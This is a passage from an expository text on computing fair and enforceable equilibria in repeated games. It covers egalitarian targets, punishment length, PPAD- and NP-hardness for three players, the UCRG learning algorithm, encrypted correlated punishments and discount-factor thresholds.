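For CD and DC, the formula gives *w* = 1.8/3.5 = 18/35. The players spend 18 of every 35 rounds on CD and 17 on DC, and each gets an average payoff of 0.926, an advantage of 0.626. No other pair scores above 0.5, the score of CC on its own. Neither joint action in the target would be acceptable alone, since CD leaves Row below its minimax value and DC does the same to Column. An agent that looked only for a single good joint action would choose CC and get about an eighth of a point less per round.

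Searching pairs of joint actions is enough to find the egalitarian target. The feasible region is a polygon whose corners are all payoffs of joint actions. The target cannot lie in the interior, since from any interior point both players could do better. It therefore lies on the boundary, where every point is either a corner or a mix of the two corners at the ends of an edge. Tossou and colleagues adapt this argument from Littman and Stone. Two players with ten actions each have 100 joint actions and 4,950 pairs, which a computer can check in an instant.

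The two players' advantages in the target are usually equal. They differ only when a single joint action is an egalitarian target and gives one player the most that player could get without pushing the other below the minimax value. Playing other joint actions more often would then not help the player with the smaller advantage, and Tossou and colleagues' definition gives the other player as much as possible.

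The Nash bargaining solution also needs at most two joint actions, because it lies on the boundary. For a given pair, the product of the advantages is a quadratic function of *w*, so its maximum also has a formula. In this game, the players reach the Nash target by playing CD in 107 of every 204 rounds, with payoffs of 0.908 for Row and 0.944 for Column. The two rules give nearly the same result here, unlike in the A/B game of the previous section, because the players can trade payoff almost one to one.

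### Long schedules in a small machine

A schedule of 35 rounds is easy to write out. But if Column's payoff from CD were 1.8001 instead of 1.8, the exact egalitarian share of CD would be 2000/3889, so the shortest schedule would have 3,889 rounds. Each extra decimal place can make the schedule about ten times longer while adding only one digit to the payoff table. An algorithm that wrote schedules out round by round could therefore take exponential time in the size of its input, even if it found the target quickly.

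Littman and Stone's strategies are finite-state machines, meaning programs with a fixed number of internal states. They can be written succinctly by using a counter instead of a separate state for each of the 3,889 rounds. The machine needs this counter and instructions to play its part in CD 2,000 times and its part in DC 1,889 times. Each number fits in 11 binary digits.

Playing all the CD rounds in one block would give Row 0.1 per round for a long time. The order of play doesn't affect long-run averages, but an agent can also spread the turns out. The agents of Tossou and colleagues compare how often they have played each joint action with its target share, and choose the next one to keep the two close. Both agents see the same history and break ties identically, so they stay coordinated without sending messages.

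A fixed schedule also lets the players detect cheating, because a single wrong action proves a deviation. If they instead drew their joint actions at random and in private, a player who was due to choose C could choose D and claim that the draw had called for it.

### Punishment for a limited time

Suppose the players simplify the target and alternate strictly between CD and DC. Row then averages 0.95 and Column 0.9. Row is tempted to cheat on CD rounds, where switching to D raises its payoff from 0.1 to 0.3. If Column never punishes this, Row can cheat on every C-turn and average (0.3 + 1.8)/2 = 1.05. Column can reach the same average by cheating on DC rounds. Without punishment, both players therefore have an incentive to abandon turn-taking.

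One round of punishment is enough to deter cheating. After Row cheats, Column plays D for one extra round, in which Row can get at most 0.3, and the schedule then continues from where it stopped. If Row cheats at every opportunity, its payoffs repeat the cycle 0.3, 0.3, 1.8 and average 0.8, which is less than the 0.95 it gets by complying. Column's payoffs from cheating also average 0.8, compared with 0.9 from complying.

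The required length follows from simple bookkeeping. Suppose a deviation gains a player at most *g* in the round in which it happens, and the player's advantage in the target is *A*. Each round of punishment costs the deviator at least *A* compared with the target, because it replaces a round at the target's average with one at the minimax value or below. A punishment phase of *T* rounds makes cheating unprofitable if

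*T* × *A* ≥ *g*.

Under strict alternation, Row's temptation is 0.2 and its advantage is 0.65, so one round of punishment is more than enough. Playing CC every round would require two, since a player who deviates gains one point and has an advantage of only 0.5. As the advantage shrinks towards zero, the number of rounds needed grows without limit. A practical, though not decisive, reason to prefer the egalitarian solution is that it makes the smallest advantage large, and so tends to produce targets that short punishments can enforce.

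Short punishments are also credible, at least in theory, because the punisher loses payoff for only finitely many rounds, which doesn't affect its long-run average. Suppose Column is in the middle of punishing Row. If Row follows its own strategy from now on, Column will never have to start another punishment, so by quitting it could avoid at most the rest of this one. Quitting therefore doesn't raise Column's average payoff, and the strategies remain an equilibrium after every history.

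This answer to the doubt at the end of the previous section, where Column had to lose 1 in every round of punishment, works only because the players ignore any finite number of rounds, including the ones in which they suffer. Players who discount future payoffs will notice the loss, and the strategies must then reward them for punishing. If the attack strategy is mixed, the reward must also leave the punisher exactly indifferent among the actions in the mix, and the right amount depends on the discount factor. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study the stricter requirement that the same strategies stay in equilibrium for every sufficiently high discount factor. They recover a folk theorem, but only with an adjusted notion of the minimax value.

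### Games with nothing to share

In some games, such as matching pennies, no feasible payoffs give both players more than their minimax values. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm checks for this case. If the smaller of the two players' advantages at the egalitarian target is practically zero, both players use their defensive strategies, without threats.

Two defensive strategies always form an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but they may not in other games. Suppose Column always gets 1, while Row's payoffs are as follows.

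| Row's payoff | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses top | 1 | 2 |
| Row chooses bottom | 0 | 3 |

Row's defensive strategy is top, which guarantees 1. Every strategy is defensive for Column, including right. If Column chooses right, Row would rather switch to bottom and get 3.

Letting Row switch strategies fixes this. In any game without mutual gains, if one player has a better reply to the other's defensive strategy, the best such reply and that defensive strategy form an equilibrium. Suppose Row switches to its best reply and gets more than its minimax value. Column, still playing defensively, gets at least its own minimax value, and must get exactly that, because otherwise both would gain. If Column could also do better by switching, the players could mix a few rounds of the resulting outcome into many rounds of the current one. Column would then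 average more than its minimax value and Row would keep most of its gain, so both would gain, which the game doesn't allow. The players can therefore repeat this equilibrium of the stage game in every round and need no punishment.

### Why the one-shot problem is harder

Most games have mutual gains, and in these games an equilibrium of the repeated game is easier to find than an equilibrium of a single round, even though the repeated game has far more strategies.

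In a one-shot equilibrium, a player who mixes several actions must be indifferent among them, which depends on the probabilities that the other player uses. If we knew which actions each player mixes, we could find the probabilities with a linear program. But those actions are hard to guess, because a player with 20 actions has more than a million possible sets of them, which makes about a trillion combinations for two players. In the repeated game, players comply because of threats rather than indifference, so a player may comply even when its action in a given round is far from a best reply, as Row does in CD. Linear programs can compute the threats directly by solving two separate problems, each involving only one player's payoffs.

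In 2005, Littman and Stone described the difficulty of the one-shot problem as a well-known open question. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng settled it soon afterwards by proving that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, because one can start at a known point in a graph and follow a path until it ends. The path may be exponentially long, and no one knows a shortcut that works in general. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. So computing an equilibrium can be hard even though Nash proved that one always exists.

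According to *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010), the two-player problem is PPAD-complete even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Approximation helps somewhat. If each player may miss out on a gain of up to ε, there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes only about (log *n*)/ε² of their *n* actions. Trying all such mixes takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that the advantage of repetition is confined to two players.

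### Payoffs that the players must learn

So far both players knew the payoff table. An agent that must learn it by playing might use a standard learning algorithm, which tries to keep its regret low. Regret usually means the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the opponent's moves held fixed. This measure is misleading in the CD/DC game because it ignores how Column's moves depend on Row's. Against any fixed list of Column's moves, Row does best with D in every round, so two agents with low regret drift to DD and earn 0.3 each.

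*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection pays 0.2 and mutual cooperation 0.6. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move get 0.6 in every round, yet their ordinary regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes a different measure, which compares the agent's payoff with what another strategy would have earned if the opponent had responded to it. Without limits on how strongly players can react to small differences in the history, no algorithm can keep this measure low in every case. With such limits, agents can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria, but the measure does not single out a fair one.

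Players can also explore the game first and compute their strategies afterwards. In Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), *Efficient learning equilibrium*, two players with *k* actions each begin by playing all *k*² joint actions once, in a fixed order. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game and play it. If one player deviates, the other uses a punishment that works even when part of the payoff table is still unknown. After a number of rounds polynomial in *k* and in the required accuracy, a player no longer gains by deviating. "Efficient" here refers to rounds of play, because computing the one-shot equilibrium is still PPAD-complete. Computing a folk-theorem target instead would avoid that problem. However, both players must see each other's payoffs, and Brafman and Tennenholtz show that an efficient learning equilibrium need not exist if they can't.

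Trying each joint action once is enough to learn its payoffs only if they never vary. Tossou and colleagues study games with random payoffs, where the players must estimate the averages from noisy samples. Small errors in these estimates are usually harmless. If Row's average payoff from CD in their example is 0.1 and the players estimate it as 0.11, the share of CD rises by 0.0015 and Column's payoff by less than 0.003. But in some games a tiny error greatly reduces one player's payoff.

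| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses top | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row chooses middle | 0.5 + ε, 0.5 + ε | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row chooses bottom | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The threat point of this game is (0.5, 0.5). If ε is 0, Row always gets 0.5 and can't have an advantage, so the egalitarian rule gives Column as much as possible, and the target is (0.5, 1). If ε is 0.001, Row can have an advantage of 0.001, but only from middle and left. Every round on top and left lowers Row's average advantage, which is never larger than Column's. The target therefore becomes (0.501, 0.501), and Column loses almost half of its payoff while Row gains 0.001.

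This result is awkward for the egalitarian rule even apart from learning, because few people who accepted the first target would call the second one fair. The targets under the other rules also jump here, but less far. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky targets, the players play top and left in about half the rounds for any small positive ε, which leaves Column with about 0.75.

Tossou and colleagues built their algorithm, UCRG, around this danger. It works in stages and recomputes its plan at the start of each one:

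1. It puts a confidence interval around each average payoff. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agents have played that joint action.
2. It takes the top of every interval and searches pairs of joint actions for the egalitarian target of this optimistic game. Optimism makes the agents try joint actions that might turn out to be good. For the threat point, by contrast, it uses a cautious estimate, so that it doesn't overstate what a player could secure alone.
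3. It checks whether a small error could be robbing one player, as in the game above. If so, the agents play the joint action that favours this player, as long as the other one stays within a small tolerance of the target.
4. If the threat point or the target is still too uncertain, the agents play the joint action that contributes most to the uncertainty.
5. The stage ends when the count of some joint action has doubled.

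Regret here is how much less a player has earned over *T* rounds than it would have earned under the egalitarian target, for whichever player has fared worse. When two copies of UCRG play each other, regret grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Single-agent learning problems typically allow √*T*. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds at the first rate, compared with 100 times as many at the second.

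No algorithm can do fundamentally better, as the game with ε shows. The agents need about 1/ε² samples of each joint action to find out whether a bonus of ε exists, and Column loses half a point in most of those rounds. If they skip the search and always play top and left, Row loses ε in every round if the bonus is real. Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and ε is 0.01. Searching then takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, while without a search Row loses 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 points. With ε = *T*^(−1/3), the loss is about *T*^(2/3) either way.

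The upper bound has large constants. With four joint actions, 100,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, it allows an average loss of nearly 0.5 per round on payoffs between 0 and 1, so it guarantees little at that length. Simulations give a better idea of performance in practice. They compared UCRG, over 50 trials of 100,000 rounds, with a common shortcut in which the agents explore for a set time, compute the egalitarian target from their estimates, and then stick to it. In a two-action version of the game with ε, the shortcut's total loss could keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, because agents that commit to the wrong target never recover. UCRG also lost less in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, where this problem does not arise.

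UCRG's guarantee for the egalitarian target holds only against a copy of itself, and the agent knows in advance whether it faces one. Against anyone else, it aims only for its minimax value, with a shortfall that grows like √*T*. In the CD/DC game, it would learn to play D in every round against a stranger, even one willing to take turns.

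## Three or more players

Littman and Stone's method doesn't extend to three players, although a linear program can still find the egalitarian target for any fixed number of players. Its variables are the shares of rounds spent on each joint action, and it maximises *t* subject to every player's advantage being at least *t*. Three players need at most three joint actions for this, just as two players need at most two. But the advantages depend on the threat point, and in a three-player game two players have to punish the third together. How far they can lower that player's payoff depends on whether they can coordinate in secret.

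Suppose two guards each have a vault to watch, and a yard lies between the vaults. Every night, each guard either stays at their own vault or goes to the yard. A thief picks one of the three places and wins 1 if no guard is there. The payoffs come from *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2008).

If each guard independently stays at the vault with probability *p*, the yard is empty with probability *p*² and each vault is empty with probability 1 − *p*. The thief goes wherever is most likely to be empty, so the guards do best by making these probabilities equal. This gives *p* = 0.618, and the thief succeeds with probability 0.382. Guards who could agree in secret every night would do better by choosing with equal probability among three plans: both stay, only the first goes to the yard, or only the second does. The thief would then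 succeed a third of the time at any of the three places. Independent guards can't match this because on about 15% of nights both go to the yard and leave both vaults open.

When the guards act independently, the thief's exact minimax value is (3 − √5)/2, which is irrational. A linear program cannot produce this value, because every payoff is 0 or 1 and a linear program with such data always has a rational optimum. The problem is not linear because the chance that both guards stay is a product of two unknowns, not a weighted sum.

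### A colouring puzzle inside a game

Borgs and colleagues, who define the minimax value with independent punishers, proved that approximating it in three-player games is NP-hard, even if all payoffs are 0 or 1. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. One well-known NP-hard problem, 3-colouring, is to decide whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured using only three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) counts it among tens of thousands of equivalent problems. A fast method for one would solve all of them, but in December 2026 it was still unknown whether such a method exists.

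The proof turns a graph with *n* nodes, where *n* is at least 4, into a game between two hiders and a guesser. Each hider names a node and a colour for it. The guesser picks one of the hiders and guesses which node that hider named. The guesser gets a payoff of 1 if the guess is correct, if the hiders give the same node different colours, or if they give two linked nodes the same colour. Otherwise the guesser gets 0.

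If the graph has a valid colouring, the hiders can hold the guesser to 1/*n*. They agree on one valid colouring in advance, and in each round each hider names a random node and the colour it has been assigned. They never expose themselves, and the guesser is right with probability 1/*n*. The hiders can't do better, because each of them must name some node with probability at least 1/*n*.

If the graph has no valid colouring, the guesser can always get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). If one of the hiders names some node with at least that probability, the guesser can keep guessing that node. Otherwise both hiders spread their choices almost evenly, each naming every node with probability at least 2/(3*n*). The guesser then guesses a node at random and is right with probability 1/*n*.

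The guesser also profits from the times when the hiders expose themselves. Imagine that each hider colours the whole graph, drawing a colour for every node with the probabilities that this hider uses for it. If the two colourings never clashed, they would be one and the same valid colouring, which doesn't exist. So there is always at least one clash, and the hiders name any particular pair of nodes with probability at least 4/(9*n*²). The guesser's payoff is therefore at least

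1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × 4/(9*n*²),

which is no less than 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²) when *n* is at least 4.

For a graph with 100 nodes, the minimax value is 0.01 if a valid colouring exists and at least 0.010033 if none does. A program that could reliably distinguish these values would solve 3-colouring. The hiders also cannot, in general, find their best punishment quickly, because anyone who knew it could estimate the minimax value by simulating play.

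The difficulty is not confined to errors as small as 0.00003. Hansen and colleagues add many copies of every action, which makes the game larger without changing its minimax value. The same gap is then large relative to the size of the game. Approximating the value to within 1/*n*^ε, where *n* now stands for the number of actions per player, is therefore NP-hard for every constant ε above 0.

An error that stays fixed as the game grows is easier to achieve. For any such error, Hansen and colleagues give an algorithm that takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time. It tries every pair of punishments in which each punisher picks uniformly at random from a short list of actions, which may include repeats. But with 100 actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, each list has 922 entries, so there are too many pairs for any computer to try.

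There may be no polynomial-time method for approximating the minmax value of a three-player game, even to within a fixed error. Eickmeyer, Hansen and Verbin (2012) show in *Approximating the minmax value of 3-player games within a constant* that such a method with an error below about 0.19 could be used to detect planted cliques, which are small groups of fully linked nodes hidden in a random graph. They assume no fast algorithm can detect these cliques.

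### The kibitzer

An agent that needs only one equilibrium, no matter which, could avoid computing the folk theorem's minimax punishments. Milder punishments may be enough, and players who repeat a one-shot equilibrium need none. Borgs and colleagues therefore also proved a stronger result, which covers every method of finding an equilibrium.

One construction adds a third player, the kibitzer (a spectator who comments on other people's play), to any two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer names one of the two original players and suggests an action for that player. If the suggested action would have earned the player more in the original game than the chosen one, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. The players receive only these payments, which are calculated from the original game's payoffs.

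If Row and Column both cooperate in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, the kibitzer can name Row and suggest defecting. Row would have earned 3 instead of 2, so Row pays the kibitzer 1. If both defect, the kibitzer can't earn anything. It would lose 1 by suggesting that Row cooperate and break even by suggesting that Row defect.

In the repeated version of any such game, Row and Column must play a one-shot equilibrium of the original game in every round. The argument has three steps:

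1. Every player can secure at least 0. Row and Column can do so by playing a best reply to each other's mix of actions, which leaves the kibitzer no profitable suggestion. The kibitzer can do so by naming Row and drawing the suggestion with the same probabilities that Row uses, because the expected payment is then 0.
2. All payments are between players, so the payoffs add up to 0. If everyone can secure at least 0, everyone gets exactly 0 in equilibrium.
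3. Suppose that in some round Row and Column's mixes are not a one-shot equilibrium. One of them could then do better with another action. The kibitzer can suggest that action, collect a positive expected payment, and secure 0 in every later round. The kibitzer would gain by deviating, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a kibitzer therefore has no cooperative equilibrium, however patient the players are. The threats that supported cooperation in the two-player game don't work against the kibitzer, because the kibitzer gets 0 in equilibrium and can always secure 0.

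An algorithm that finds equilibria of three-player repeated games would thus also find one-shot equilibria of two-player games. Borgs and colleagues conclude that the three-player repeated problem is PPAD-complete, like the two-player one-shot problem. Their proof uses a randomised translation between the two problems. PPAD is the class of search problems that one can solve by following a path, which may be very long. It includes discrete versions of finding a Brouwer fixed point. Brouwer's theorem implies, for example, that if someone crumples a map and drops it on an identical flat one, some point of the crumpled map lies directly above the same point of the flat one. The theorem guarantees that this point exists but gives no quick way to find it. In 3-colouring, by contrast, the question is whether a solution exists.

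The result also holds for approximate equilibria of games with discounting. Borgs and colleagues use δ for the weight of the present round, so the payoff *t* rounds ahead has weight δ(1 − δ)^*t*, and the usual discount factor is 1 − δ. A small δ complicates the proof, because a large mistake in one round then reduces the total payoff only slightly. If δ is 0.01, a mistake that lowers Row's first-round payoff by 0.1 reduces Row's total payoff by only 0.001, and an approximate equilibrium may allow that. But the kibitzer can exploit mistakes in every round, so the mistakes must be small on average. Borgs and colleagues therefore simulate about 1/δ rounds against a kibitzer who always makes the best suggestion, and check each round for an approximate one-shot equilibrium. Each simulation finds one with probability at least 1/2.

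One weakness of the construction is that the players have nothing to share, since the threat point and the only feasible and enforceable payoffs are both 0 for everyone. Borgs and colleagues respond by letting each player slightly lower all the others' payoffs without lowering their own, so that everyone can gain from cooperation. Their argument still works, but only if these gains are smaller than the error that the approximate equilibrium allows, so it does not show that equilibria are hard to find in games where everyone can gain a lot. If some target gives every player an advantage of at least 0.1, the players can enforce it with punishments that miss the minimax values by 0.1. Hansen and colleagues' slow algorithm can find such punishments in less than exponential time.

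The theorem also limits what learning strategies can achieve. If a fast, general-purpose strategy for games with three or more players were always a best reply when everyone else used it, it would compute equilibria, which contradicts the theorem unless every PPAD problem is easy. Strategies that minimise regret are fast, so in some games a player whose opponents all use one would do better with a different strategy. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) examines the common defence that players will eventually reach an equilibrium even if nobody can compute it quickly. It proves that no easily computed learning process with certain properties can reach an equilibrium in all games, unless complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

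### Punishers with a shared secret

The punishers do better when they can coordinate, and their best punishment also becomes easy to compute. Kontogiannis and Spirakis showed in 2008 that letting the punishers correlate their actions restores the linear program, as Andersen and Conitzer (2013) note in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*. The program is the same as for two players, except that it solves for the probability of each pair of actions, one action per punisher. With ten actions per player, it has 100 unknown probabilities and ten constraints, each of which caps the punished player's payoff from one action. Coordination also solves the problem with the kibitzer, because Row and Column can hold the kibitzer to 0 with any joint distribution under which no fixed suggestion earns a positive average payoff. These conditions are linear, unlike those for a one-shot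 equilibrium with independent mixes.

Correlated punishments also affect which target is fair. They lower the thief's value from 0.382 to 0.333, which makes the thief's advantage larger at every outcome. An egalitarian rule that starts from the lower value therefore tends to give the thief less.

The punishers still need shared randomness that the punished player can't observe. If they followed a published random sequence, the thief would read it and go to whichever place was empty. If they had a private channel, they could agree on a secret plan before play begins, but in a repeated game players may only be able to communicate through moves that everybody sees.

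Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, solve this problem with public-key encryption. Each player publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps private a second key needed to read them. Halpern and colleagues accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but dispute the conclusion drawn from it. One reason to care whether equilibria are easy to compute is that players have limited computing power, and the same limits should then apply to a player who deviates. Borgs and colleagues let a deviator use any strategy, including ones that no computer could carry out in a reasonable time. Halpern and colleagues restrict all players to polynomial-time programs that can keep private information in memory.

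The strategy has three phases. In the first, the players follow a fixed schedule of joint actions. If someone deviates, the second phase begins, and the others use their moves to establish a shared secret. Each of these punishers divides their actions into two groups, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and sends a public key this way over a number of rounds. One punisher then picks a random number, the seed, encrypts it with the others' keys and sends it in the same way. In the last phase, all the punishers feed the seed and the round number into the same pseudorandom function, which produces numbers that no fast program can distinguish from random ones. They use these numbers to draw their joint punishment for each round. The deviator has seen every message but can't read the seed, so the deviator's payoff is at most negligibly higher than it would be if the punishers coordinated using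 truly random numbers.

With this strategy, an algorithm can compute an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, provided the players are patient enough. Suppose sending the keys and the seed takes 1,000 rounds and the deviator gains up to 1 in each. With a discount factor of δ, the deviator's average gain per round over the whole game can be as high as 1,000(1 − δ), so keeping it below 0.01 requires a discount factor of at least 0.99999. Players who expect to meet a few hundred times can't rely on this method unless they can exchange the secret outside the game.

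To make the punishment credible, Halpern and colleagues also construct a version with a temporary punishment, after which the players return to the schedule. They define a form of subgame perfection for players with limited computing power, which requires that no fast program can gain much by deviating after any history, whatever the players have in memory. Encryption complicates this because, once a player has published a key, some program will happen to contain the matching secret key, even though nobody could find that program quickly. The players therefore create new keys after each deviation from the schedule, which limits how much such a program could gain.

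The method also works for some games with many players. A payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, but it can be written compactly if each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. Punishing a player then involves only that player's neighbours.

This is a good answer to Borgs and colleagues if the players are computers, but it depends on other problems being hard. If someone found a fast way to break every public-key scheme, the deviator could read the seed and anticipate each punishment. The strategies are also an equilibrium only against deviations that a player could feasibly compute. This is weaker than an equilibrium in the usual sense, but it is probably enough for most practical purposes.

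### Punishments that are harsh enough

Andersen and Conitzer drop a different requirement. A punishment only has to make the deviator regret deviating, so there is often no need to find the harshest one. Their algorithm assumes that players care about long-run averages, and it works as follows for *m* players with *n* actions each:

1. For each player who might deviate, every other player picks *k* actions at random and plans to punish by mixing evenly among them.
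2. The algorithm computes each player's best payoff against these punishments. This is the player's punishment value, which can't be lower than the minimax value.
3. It goes through the joint actions one at a time until it finds one that gives every player at least their punishment value. The players repeat this joint action in every round and punish anyone who deviates.
4. If no joint action qualifies, the algorithm reports failure.

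Any answer the algorithm returns is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates can average at most the punishment value from then on. The punishers randomise independently, so they need no shared secret.

To see why this often works, suppose every payoff in the game is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each action of the punished player then earns the average of *k*^(*m* − 1) random payoffs, which is close to 1/2 when *k* is large enough. Even the best of the *n* actions is unlikely to earn much more. The chance that any player's punishment value exceeds *w*, for *w* above 1/2, is at most

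*m* *n* exp(−2*k*^(*m* − 1) (*w* − 1/2)²).

If all punishment values were exactly 1/2, one joint action in eight would satisfy three players, and the search would end quickly.

In a game with three players and 100 actions each, Andersen and Conitzer's bounds guarantee a 99% chance of success with *k* = 7. The bounds are conservative and allow for punishment values as high as 0.835, at which only about one joint action in 223 qualifies. Even so, the algorithm reads at most about 18,000 of the game's 3 million payoffs, or 0.6%, which helps when each payoff is hard to compute.

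Andersen and Conitzer also tested the idea on GAMUT, a standard collection of game generators, because real games are not random tables. They used 1,000 games for each setting. The algorithm drew new punishments after a number of unsuccessful tries and kept the best ones found for each player. It ran alongside the linear program, and they counted the computing time of both until one finished. The combination therefore never takes more than twice as long as the linear program alone.

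For two players, the combination was faster on random games, the traveller's dilemma, wars of attrition and minimum-effort games, in which everyone's payoff depends on the least effort anyone makes. It was slower on price and quantity competition between firms, majority voting, location games, guessing two thirds of the average, and random zero-sum games. The results were similar for three players, where the linear program allowed correlated punishments. It happened to return independent ones in about 40% of cases, compared with more than 80% for the combination.

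Zero-sum games are the worst case for the algorithm because the players have nothing to gain together. In matching pennies, both players have a minimax value of 0, but every joint action gives one of them −1, so the algorithm always fails. The kibitzer's game has a similar problem. Some joint actions give everyone 0, but to deter the kibitzer, Row and Column must be able to hold the kibitzer to exactly 0. The punishments that do this are the one-shot equilibria of the original game, and random mixes of *k* actions will rarely be among them. The games in the hardness proof therefore resemble those on which the algorithm fails, because the players in both have little or nothing to gain together.

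The punishers can also improve a weak punishment by searching for an equilibrium of their contest with the deviator, in which neither punisher can hurt the deviator more by changing only their own mix. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) contrasts such equilibria, which a computer can approximate in polynomial time, with the best joint punishment, which is NP-hard to find. But the equilibrium they find may be a much milder punishment than the best one. Suppose the deviator gets 0 if both punishers choose left, 0.5 if both choose right, and 1 if they differ. Both choosing right is an equilibrium because a punisher who switched alone would raise the deviator's payoff to 1, even though switching together would lower it to 0.

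The problem becomes harder when each side has two players. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an approximate equilibrium between two such teams is PPAD-complete when the permitted error shrinks as the game grows. The problem is therefore as hard as in general games, even with only two opposed interests, if teammates have to randomise independently.

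None of these shortcuts chooses a fair target. Andersen and Conitzer's algorithm stops at the first joint action that everyone would accept, so in the CD/DC game of the previous section it could never find the better outcome that comes from taking turns. Its punishment values could be used in a linear program for the egalitarian target, but they depend on which actions the algorithm happened to draw. A rough punishment value is enough for deterrence if it lies below the target, but players need the minimax values themselves to apply a fairness rule that measures advantages from them. In games with more than two players, the NP-hardness result is therefore a bigger problem for fairness than for stability. Correlated punishments have the further benefit of a threat point that players can compute exactly.

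### Which games are hard in practice

NP-hardness and PPAD-completeness rule out a fast method that works for every game, unless all problems in the class are easy, but a fast method could still work on most of the games people care about. According to Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), existing tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of NP-complete problems. The proofs also concern games that keep growing. If the punished player has only a few actions, Hansen and colleagues can approximate the minimax value to high precision in polynomial time, because each punisher never needs to mix more actions than the punished player has. The thief has three options, for example, so each guard would need to mix at most three posts, even with hundreds to choose from.

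Restricting attention to a familiar type of game doesn't always make the threat point easier to compute. Borgs and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard in fully symmetric three-player games. It is also hard in network congestion games with many players, where everyone picks a route and shared roads cause delays. In the proof for congestion games, each punisher represents a variable in a logical formula and chooses a route that corresponds to true or false. The punishers can block every route of the punished player exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true.

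The problem is easier in anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each action but not on who they are, as when drivers care only how many cars are on each road. If the number of actions is fixed, the threat point can be approximated to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time, even with many players. Approximate one-shot equilibria are also easy to find in these games, so repetition isn't needed to make equilibrium computation feasible, though it can still support better outcomes. Borgs and colleagues left open whether any natural class of games with three or more players has one-shot equilibria that are hard to compute but threats that are easy to compute, as two-player games do.

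## Computing every credible outcome when players discount the future

Littman and Stone's algorithm assumes that players care only about their long-run average payoffs. If players discount the future, the targets they can sustain depend on how patient they are.

In the CD/DC game, mutual C pays each player 0.8 and mutual D pays each 0.3, while a player who chooses D alone gets 1.8 and leaves the other with 0.1 (Row) or 0 (Column). Suppose any deviation leads to mutual D forever. If both are supposed to choose C in every round, a player who deviates gets 1.8 once and 0.3 from then on. Mutual C is therefore stable if

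0.8 ≥ 1.8(1 − δ) + 0.3δ,

which means that δ must be at least 2/3.

Now suppose the players alternate between CD and DC. Column is most tempted in a DC round, where it gets 0 and could get 0.3 by switching to D. If Column complies, its payoffs are 0, 1.8, 0, 1.8 and so on, which are worth 1.8δ/(1 + δ) on the scale of one round. If it deviates, it gets 0.3 in every round. Column therefore complies if

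1.8δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 0.3,

or δ ≥ 0.2. Row gets 0.1 instead of 0 in its bad rounds, so a discount factor of 0.133 is enough for Row.

No other punishment would lower these thresholds, because mutual D already holds both players to their minimax values. Players with a discount factor between 0.2 and 2/3 can therefore take turns but can't cooperate steadily. Turn-taking needs less patience because a player gains at most 0.3 by cheating on it, compared with 1 by cheating on mutual C.

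Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, give a general rule for players who do the same thing in every round and punish by returning to a one-shot equilibrium. If *M* is a player's highest payoff in the stage game, *v* the target payoff and *e* the equilibrium payoff, it is enough that

δ ≥ (*M* − *v*)/(*M* − *e*).

For mutual C this is again (1.8 − 0.8)/(1.8 − 0.3) = 2/3. The rule assumes that a deviator can get their highest payoff at any time, which is true under mutual C but not in the rounds of a turn-taking schedule where a player is tempted.

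The exact egalitarian target of the CD/DC game requires more patience than strict alternation. It has 18 CD rounds and 17 DC rounds, so even the most evenly spread schedule has two CD rounds in a row. Row must then accept a payoff of 0.1 twice before its next DC round, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.41. When players discount the future, the order of turns also affects fairness. If δ is 0.5 and the players alternate starting with CD, Row's discounted payoff is 0.67 and Column's is 1.2. If they start with DC, Row gets 1.23 and Column gets 0.6.

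### Today's payoff and tomorrow's promise

Checking schedules one at a time can't show which targets are impossible, because there are infinitely many. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990), Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to compute all equilibrium payoffs at once. Their method works on sets of payoff pairs and uses the fact that play after the first round of a subgame-perfect equilibrium is itself a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

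Any discounted payoff therefore has two parts. If the players choose joint action *a* today, and *w* is the payoff pair they can expect from tomorrow on if both comply, then

*v* = (1 − δ) *g*(*a*) + δ*w*,

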